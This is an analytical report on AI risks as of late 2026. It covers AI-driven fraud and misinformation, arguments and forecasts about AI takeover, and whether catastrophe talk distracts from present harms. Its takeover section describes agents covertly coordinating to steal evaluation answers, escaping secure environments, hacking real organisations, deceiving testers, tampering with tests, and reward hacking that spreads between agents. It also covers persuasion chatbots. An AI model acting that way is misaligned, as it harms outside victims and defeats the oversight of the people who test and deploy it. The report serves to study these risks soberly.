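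Not all of the $21 billion involves deception, let alone AI, and neither the total nor the trend shows AI's share. The FBI's figure for 2020 was $4.2 billion, so losses grew by about 57% a year in the two years before ChatGPT became widely used, and by about 27% a year in the three years after. Fraud was already growing quickly without AI, though AI may have kept losses rising when they would otherwise have levelled off.

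Forecasts give a rough idea of what AI could add. Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts to predict reported losses if AI progressed slowly or rapidly up to 2030. These are the median answers:

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

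The gap in 2031 is $24 billion, more than all the losses reported in 2025. Many respondents named deception through deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages as a main cause. The gap reflects respondents' judgement, and it excludes harm from AI that criminals would use even if progress were slow. Neither column includes losses that victims never report.

### Why more falsehoods may do little harm

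The best-known sceptics are the researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), written with Hugo Mercier, they argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They applied the argument to elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025).

They mainly argue that the harm is limited by how many people see a falsehood and want to believe it, not by the supply of falsehoods. Even before AI, anyone could invent a story in minutes, and the internet contained far more falsehoods than anyone could read. AI does little to increase the time people spend reading or their desire for false stories, so a website that publishes ten times as many false articles will not get ten times as many readers.

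Simon and Altay make a similar point about quality. They argue that better fakes add little because propagandists could already edit photographs or put false captions on real ones, and people who liked the message seldom checked. Counts from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, fit this account. By 26 October, before the midterms, it had found 432 appearances of 32 false claims on 12 platforms, and it did not find that AI had produced all of them.

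Older research supports the claim that most people see little false news. Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated in 2020 that fake news made up about 0.15% of Americans' daily media use. Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that 1% of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources during the 2016 election.

This is a strong argument against expecting large amounts of AI content to change how whole countries think, but a weaker reason to ignore misinformation altogether, because a small group of committed believers can threaten election workers or refuse vaccines during an epidemic. Both studies counted only content from known sources of fake news, so they missed misleading claims by politicians and mainstream outlets. Neither the sceptics' data nor their argument applies to fraud, because a criminal needs to deceive only one person with access to money.

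### How agents and chatbots could change the limits

Newer uses of AI could get around the limits on demand and reach. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), by Daniel Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues, describes networks of AI agents that run many accounts, keep up consistent personalities and adjust to people's reactions. Such agents could join existing online communities and make a fringe opinion look popular, without having to attract readers to a dubious website.

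In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence reports described coordinated TikTok accounts promoting the surprise winner, Călin Georgescu. The case was not mainly about AI, and whether the accounts won him many votes is still disputed. But suspicion of manipulation was enough to cancel an election, which is itself a serious harm.

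Personal chatbots also weaken the argument about reach, because people ask them questions and trust many of the answers. Campaigns have begun to use AI for personalised contact with voters, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. A persuasive model need not be expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to choose a small open model's replies, which raised its persuasive effect from about six points to nine, as much as a version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could run something similar without the safeguards of a large AI company.

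By a rough calculation, if all of the 8% of American adults who asked a chatbot about the election had used one that argued hard for the same side, and each had moved 10 points, the average shift across all adults would have been 0.8 points, falling to about 0.3 a month later. That is small, but some elections are closer. A campaign with its own chatbot could not reach nearly so many people, but the company behind a popular one could, and outsiders would find it hard to notice a change in how the chatbot answered political questions. If chatbots become most people's main source of news, the possible shift would be several times larger.

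The reply therefore shows that old limits may not hold, but it doesn't show that anyone has overcome them. Campaigns and governments have had capable chatbots for two years, and researchers still have no well-measured case of AI persuasion deciding a vote.

### A leading danger or a leading worry

The evidence is uneven across the different kinds of harm:

| Harm | What researchers have measured | What people infer from it |
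|---|---|---|
| Cheaper falsehoods | Ad spending, individual influence operations | More people believe false things |
| Persuasion | Changes of opinion in paid experiments | Changed votes |
| Chatbots' mistakes | Error rates on voting questions | People who lost their vote |
| Lost trust | False denials that worked against written reports | Widespread disbelief in true evidence |
| Fraud | Total reported losses, individual deepfake thefts | The share of losses due to AI |

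*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that AI-made misinformation is already spreading widely and undermining social trust, though it is "arguably" not yet at an intolerable level. The claim that it is already undermining trust goes beyond what researchers have measured, since fakes can spread widely without being the reason trust falls.

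AI misinformation is a leading worry, but on present evidence it is only a moderate danger. Fraud is the best reason to give it high priority now, because victims lose money and banks and police can act against it. But even if AI were behind all of the $21 billion in losses, that would be about a tenth of the $210 billion a year that AI would add to American output after a decade, by Acemoglu's low estimate. Losses of trust could matter more than fraud in the long run, but they are the hardest harm to measure and the easiest to blame on AI without proof.

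Leaders who ranked misinformation near the top of a two-year list of risks may still have good reasons, since they were ranking false information from every source. But their answers are poor evidence that AI has made the problem much worse.

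## How likely and how near a takeover is

Evidence from 2026 supports two parts of the argument for putting takeover first, that AI progress has sped up and that AI agents sometimes break through the limits people set for them. But nobody has seen an AI system try to gain lasting power over people, so that part of the argument still rests on reasoning. The closest forecasts below put the chance of deaths on an enormous scale at anywhere from under 0.1% by 2030 to 10% by 2100. None gives the chance of a takeover itself.

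The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument is the easiest to test, because he splits it into separate claims. As Thorstad (2026) sets it out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Carlsmith holds that by 2070:

1. People will be able to build powerful AI agents at an affordable cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
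4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in ways that matter a great deal.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all power.
6. This loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Companies already compete to build and sell AI agents, so the incentives need no further proof. The other claims do.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Between mid-August and late October 2026, a small team from METR investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR also estimated that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years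 to October 2025 (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its existence. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone who looked only at public models could still interpret the trend as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better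 AI.) The unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend, but outsiders can't examine them.

Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access and free use of models.

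The most important caveat for takeover is that METR measured work that software can grade, and warned that progress on "messy" tasks might not have sped up as much. An AI trying to take power would face many messy tasks, such as winning allies, running organisations and reacting to opponents who change their plans. Chan and Huamani quote METR's view that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might soon change, and METR found no shortage of computing power or data that would stop progress from accelerating further.

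AI progress can be speeding up even if today's models are not dangerous enough to take over. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### From faster research to superhuman researchers

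Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger boost to the researchers themselves. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation goes roughly like this:

1. AI improves through more training compute and through better methods. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To get from two units to four while compute grows at its old rate, better methods must contribute three.
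2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same compute takes nine times as much labour, because 3² = 9.
3. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster, so AI must help more and more just to keep progress at the new pace.

Cotra uses a range of four to nine times for the second step and arrives at a boost of about ten times, which she calls very uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimate about twelve times. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR's earlier trial found that programmers greatly overestimated how much AI sped them up. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That requires each improvement to speed up the next one by more than the growing difficulty of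 finding ideas slows it down.

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within a week of METR's assessment. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, every forecaster expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They compared several methods:

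| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's model, fitted to METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in AI's research judgement continues at a constant rate | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic keeps automating research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Employees' estimates of AI's help keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

These results agree more closely than independent estimates would, because all four methods rely on data from Anthropic. If METR's figure is too high, several of the dates are too early.

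The AI Futures Project has also revised its forecasts often. When it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, its members considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, but the group now believes the 1.7 figure is right.

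A forecast that can shift by more than a year in one quarter is a poor basis for planning around a particular month, but the latest surprises have all been towards faster progress. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The evidence is now good enough to take seriously the possibility that AI will be able to do most research by itself before 2030, though such an AI would still need both a motive and an opportunity to take power.

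### Agents that attacked real organisations

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved thousands of OpenAI's agents. They coordinated through a hidden message board, posting over 70,000 messages while trying to do well on a test, according to Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

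Other cases soon came to light. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet from a supposedly secure internal environment and hacked into companies. In early August, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The same evaluation found signs of deception, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker).

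Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, counts at least three affected labs and argues that a person could switch off the safeguard at every step. Testers may have a good reason to do so, since they cannot learn how well a model hacks if it refuses every hacking task. The incidents are therefore better evidence about what agents may do when a safeguard is missing than about products that customers use with the safeguards on. Safeguards will be missing again, because people make mistakes and some developers use fewer safeguards than others.

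Ward traces the pattern to a chess experiment by Palisade Research, which told models to beat a chess program too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly but tampered with the game in 88% of its runs. The agents in the 2026 incidents also seem to have pursued the result their testers wanted by means that weren't allowed. Unlike o3, they did this to outside organisations that had not agreed to take part.

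These incidents support the claims that agents can defeat some of the barriers around them, that they may do so unprompted, and that large numbers of them can cooperate without their developers' knowledge. A year earlier, a sceptic could have called all three claims speculative. But an agent that breaks into a company to find test answers has a very limited goal, and no obvious use for power once the test is over.

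It is harder to establish whether the agents would have gone further. Greenblatt and two METR researchers, Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what happened. METR wants independent investigators of such incidents to examine whether agents tried to deceive people, whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

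### How often agents cheat

Agents cheat much more often than they hack other companies, so cheating is easier to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the security start-up Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the score, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

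The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and, for the Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 models, from InternetUA:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
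| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Two of the most capable models are near the top of the table, which is evidence that cheating doesn't inevitably come with capability. Developers can apparently do a lot to reduce it. In July, by contrast, the AI Security Institute had found that all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

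Even a low cheating rate can produce many cheating agents when companies run large numbers of them. If 10,000 agents each attempted one task and cheated at Astra's rate, 80 would cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, suggests that the others might copy them. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models, Vaid let agents see their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

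Vaid's agents started from a much higher rate than Gray Swan's best models. When Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. A small change in instructions or setting may therefore matter as much as the choice of model. The experiments also show how a fault that is rare in single agents could become common in a group, and a developer would need to prevent this before letting thousands of agents work together.

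### What the expert panel forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, which produced the forecasts of cybercrime losses, also asked about catastrophe. It was the ninth survey of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and it counted as a catastrophe any event that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These were the median answers:

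| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The panel answered before METR's assessment, but its answers remain more useful than most because each assumes a particular pace of progress. News about the pace changes how much weight to give each column. Suppose an official accepts both figures for 2100, gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and ignores any pace between the two. Her overall estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If she raises the chance of rapid progress to 60% because of METR's findings, her estimate rises to 6.8%.

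An AI takeover and an event that kills a tenth of humanity could each happen without the other, as is true of takeover and extinction. The panel's figures therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on the chance of takeover. The Delphi study's higher figures can't be used instead, because they covered far smaller catastrophes.

The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the general public 35%. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, followed by events involving military systems. An AI could cause most of these disasters without seeking power.

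Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, and expertise in AI doesn't make someone a good forecaster. This is a strong objection to treating 10% as a measurement. It is partly answered by the institute's survey of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. They gave the smaller disaster a 70% chance, higher than the AI experts did. Their skill at predicting the next few years may not extend to 2050, but their answer makes it harder to dismiss concern about AI as peculiar to AI specialists.

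Some of the panel's forecasts can be tested sooner. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds. The American export controls on Anthropic's models came two days after the survey closed but didn't count, because the models had already been released. Until more of these forecasts are tested, the lack of a track record is a reason to use wide ranges.

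### Whether having goals leads to seeking power

Thorstad's June 2026 paper challenges the argument, which Hinton also makes, that an AI may seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power would be useful to many agents, but argues that it doesn't follow that they would seek it whatever they had to sacrifice, and still less that they would seek so much that humanity permanently lost control. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

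Believers in the argument often reply that training may give an AI goals without such scruples. Training has produced unintended behaviour in many small cases. One program, rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks these systems are very simple and show nothing close to a wish to disempower humanity. Language models understand what people mean far better. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave the right moral reasons.

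Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorems in 2021. They measure a position's power by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have. Positions with more options usually have more power in this sense.

A toy case shows how the proof works. An agent can either shut down or enter a room and stay permanently in one of two places. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six different orders, and shutting down is best in only two of them. If the room had 99 places, shutting down would be best in one order in 100. In this sense, staying switched on is best for "most" goals.

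Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking over the world, and that an agent with more power in Turner's sense might use it to save whales. He also argues that counting states can give the opposite result. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a set of 1,000 harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same counting, most goals now favour going to Dreamland, so developers could make an agent safe by telling it about the place. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would see all the dream states as much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to what agents do.

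His most fundamental objection is that training does not pick goals at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her cross the street, but it isn't luck that a decently raised person prefers to help.

The incidents of 2026 weaken one part of Thorstad's case. A model's answer to a moral question in a chat is poor evidence of what it will do as an agent with a difficult task and powerful tools. The models that attacked real organisations were much more advanced than GPT-4o and could presumably have explained why hacking strangers is wrong, but they did it anyway.

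A second reply is that Carlsmith's argument requires only some misaligned agents to seek power, while Thorstad mostly disputes the claim that a wide range of them would. When companies run millions of agents, even a rare fault may produce some that seek power. This reply is fair, but people and probably other AI systems would resist a few rogue agents, so the rarer the fault, the more capable the faulty agents would need to be to take over.

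Neither reply shows that an AI is likely to seek permanent control over humanity. Thorstad's main conclusion therefore stands that the leading arguments don't establish this claim without further assumptions about how developers build and train the AI. He doesn't claim to have shown that it is false. His objections also don't apply to the gradual route described by Kulveit and colleagues, because people could hand over control to AI systems that never sought it.

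### Whether behaviour in tests carries over

Testers look for trouble. They choose tasks on which cheating pays and may remove safeguards that customers would have, so a model's conduct in tests can look worse than its conduct at work. Reports from ordinary users provide a rough check. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier sorted them by harm:

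| Harm | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| No real damage | 40.7% |
| Recoverable loss | 38.1% |
| Real cost to recover | 17.1% |
| Irreversible or critical harm | 3.4% |

These reports show that agents misbehave outside laboratories, but not how often, because nobody has verified the reports and people seldom post about an agent that behaved well. Most of the misbehaviour was minor. The most common specific complaint was overeagerness, where an agent did more than its user wanted. Unauthorised access appeared in 6.6% of reports.

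Tests can also make a model look better than it is, because a model that recognises a test may behave well until it is over. Thorstad agrees that an AI with harmful goals would have a reason to hide them. Whether test behaviour reflects real behaviour is hardly in question for the July and August incidents, because those artificial tests had real victims.

Some evidence suggests that cheating in one setting can lead to misbehaviour in others. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. Cawley (2026) quotes the same concern about Gray Swan's results in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. These findings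 are a good reason to take small offences seriously, but no experiment cited here has followed a model from cheating on a task to seeking lasting control.

### Observation and argument

By December 2026, Carlsmith's claims have very different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents are possible | Observed for well-specified tasks, forecast for messy ones |
| People have strong incentives to build them | Observed |
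| Alignment is much harder than building something attractive but misaligned | Mixed: developers sell models that cheat, but the best rarely do so in tests |
| Some misaligned agents will seek power over people | Observed only as unauthorised access for narrow ends |
| The problem will grow until humanity loses all power | Argument only |
| That loss would be an existential catastrophe | Argument and moral judgement |

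The new evidence bears more on how near a takeover could be than on how likely it is. If AI can do most AI research by 2027 or 2028, a system capable of taking over could exist soon afterwards. The evidence is weakest on whether it would try and whether people could stop it. It doesn't justify a precise probability, but the companies' own record doesn't support enough confidence in alignment and containment to justify an estimate of zero.

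If an agent tried to keep its access after finishing its task, or resisted shutdown outside a test, that would be much stronger evidence of power-seeking than anything seen in July. The case for expecting a takeover would be much weaker if developers gave far more capable agents wide access for several years and independent testers found less cheating and no more break-ins.

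## Whether attention to one risk takes from the other

Reading about catastrophe from AI does not seem to make people less worried about AI's present harms, according to the largest experiments on the question. Nobody has properly measured whether attention to catastrophe takes money, researchers or legislators' time away from present harms. Government agendas since 2023 suggest that economic growth and competition with other countries pushed both kinds of risk aside for a while. The risk of catastrophe returned to the American agenda in 2026, after AI agents attacked real companies.

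### What would have to be scarce

The distraction argument, which Mollick and Huang both use, needs some limited resource that catastrophe takes away from present harms. Critics have different resources in mind, and some are much more limited than others:

| Resource | How fixed the total is | Sign of distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | Not fixed, since people can worry more about both | Readers of extinction stories worry less about fraud or bias |
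| News space | Fixed on a front page, hardly at all online | Fewer stories on present harms when extinction is in the news |
| Money | Fixed in one year's budget, but new donors may appear | A funder cuts its grants for present harms |
| Researchers | Fixed for a few years | Specialists in present harms change subject |
| Legislators' time | Almost fixed | Hearings and votes on present harms wait |

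Even if total spending is fixed, money for preventing an AI catastrophe may come from something other than work on AI's present harms. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on reducing present harms and decides to spend $5 million on preventing catastrophe. The present-harms programme loses $5 million if the foundation takes the money from there, but nothing if it takes the money from its work on ocean pollution. The programme could even gain if the publicity about AI persuades another donor to help. A rise in spending on catastrophe is therefore not by itself evidence of distraction from present harms.

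Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the versions found in the press into a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for regulating themselves.
3. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
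4. Politicians write laws for AI that does not exist yet.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from real harms today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

They found weak evidence for most of these points. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives had money and influence before anyone asked them about extinction, and those in industries such as tobacco used theirs to play down risks. Companies still had to answer for present harms. In February 2024, for example, Google took an image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.

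On the fourth effect, Swoboda and colleagues pointed to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom had signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Their answer is out of date, because politicians now pass laws about catastrophic risk too. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the safety of frontier models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists these laws in describing a federal bill.

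The second premise is still doubtful, because a state can pass both kinds of law. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about bias might want developers to remove prejudiced material from their training data, while someone worried about takeover might consider that useless. They still conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, so critics may want an independent assessment.

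### What people thought after reading about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on public concern. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people:

| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February | 3,000 Americans |
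| 2 | 21 May | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons |
| 3 | 13 June | 4,800 Americans |

They randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text: one group read about AI as an existential threat, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

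Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The researchers asked how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. They separated these questions because the first study's "capability" question seemed to mix likelihood with impact.

People who had read about existential threats thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The distraction argument predicts that their ratings of immediate harms would fall. These are the changes in those ratings:

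| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

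Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically significant. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. This fall narrowly misses statistical significance, and a supporter of the distraction argument could fairly cite it. But it did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants and in which each participant rated every harm instead of one chosen at random. Based on a rough calculation from Study 3's unadjusted p-value, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

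Concern about present harms also stayed high. In every group of Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, so they put present harms first mostly because they expected them to happen, much like the official in the invented example who worried most about misinformation.

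Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

An important weakness of the experiments is that participants could give both risks a ten, so they never had to choose between them. The results might have been different if the researchers had asked them to divide 100 points or an imaginary budget between the risks. Participants also read only five headlines, and months of alarming news could affect people differently. All three studies took place two years before the warnings of September 2026.

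Hoes and Gilardi also did not test whether reading about present harms makes people take catastrophe less seriously, so their results don't rule that out. Some people who fear a takeover complain that arguments about bias and free speech have made politicians hostile to anything called "AI safety".

Research on AI campaigns suggests that extinction never distracted the public much. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't picture how such a disaster would affect them. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more when a message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners against AI takeover might gain support by talking about present harms. Since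 the paper appeared in November 2025, though, the public has heard AI researchers say that their own work could kill everyone.

### Why voters' opinions are not leaders' agendas

The Hoes and Gilardi experiments measured what the public believed, while a government's agenda depends on meetings, staff and money. A minister could remain worried about fraud after a briefing on AI takeover and still cancel a meeting on fraud. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open its effect on agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

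A committee of Britain's House of Lords concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee wanted attention on cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, although it accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. The article itself argues that wealthy countries' fear of extinction draws investment into the digital economy, while people in poorer countries suffer the harms. Disinformation campaigns in Kenya, for example, were doing damage before chatbots existed.

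Arvind Narayanan, one of the three founders of STABL, used to find the distraction argument convincing, but in 2025 he said publicly that he had been wrong. He thinks the distraction has not happened, either in individual opinion or among the coalitions that lobby governments. In his view, campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since 2023, though they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

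### Early indicators from 2023

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on an analysis that Grunewald published in late 2023, about half a year after the statement on extinction. Grunewald looked for signs that present harms had lost attention since the statement, examining policy, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants, and drawing a comparison with environmental campaigns.

The policy evidence was mainly President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023. It came when concern about catastrophe was at its height, but it also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. That year, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights.

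Grunewald estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches for other subjects, after allowing for general interest in AI. For each standard deviation increase in searches about existential risk, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by the same amount. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is false.

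Grants are better evidence because money is more limited than interest. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, then $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. The average annual amount rose from $114,000 to about $443,000. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

These figures count against a sudden collapse in support. They can't show what the groups would have received without the talk of extinction, because ChatGPT had made donors more interested in AI in general. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so they may have begun considering some of these grants before the statement. Grunewald worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction, as the analysis discloses.

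Grunewald came to think that the dispute should be about how likely an AI catastrophe is, rather than about distraction. If the chance is practically zero, an hour spent on it is wasted even if nobody would have spent that hour on bias. If the chance is 5%, it deserves some time even if other work gets less. People who call existential risk a distraction usually also think it very unlikely, so evidence about where grants and headlines go may not change their minds.

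### What the summits put first

The hosts of the four large international summits on AI changed the subject as they went:

| Summit | Official name | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Misuse and loss of control of the most capable models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Investment, work, AI in the public interest, trust |
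| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Economic development and wider access to AI |

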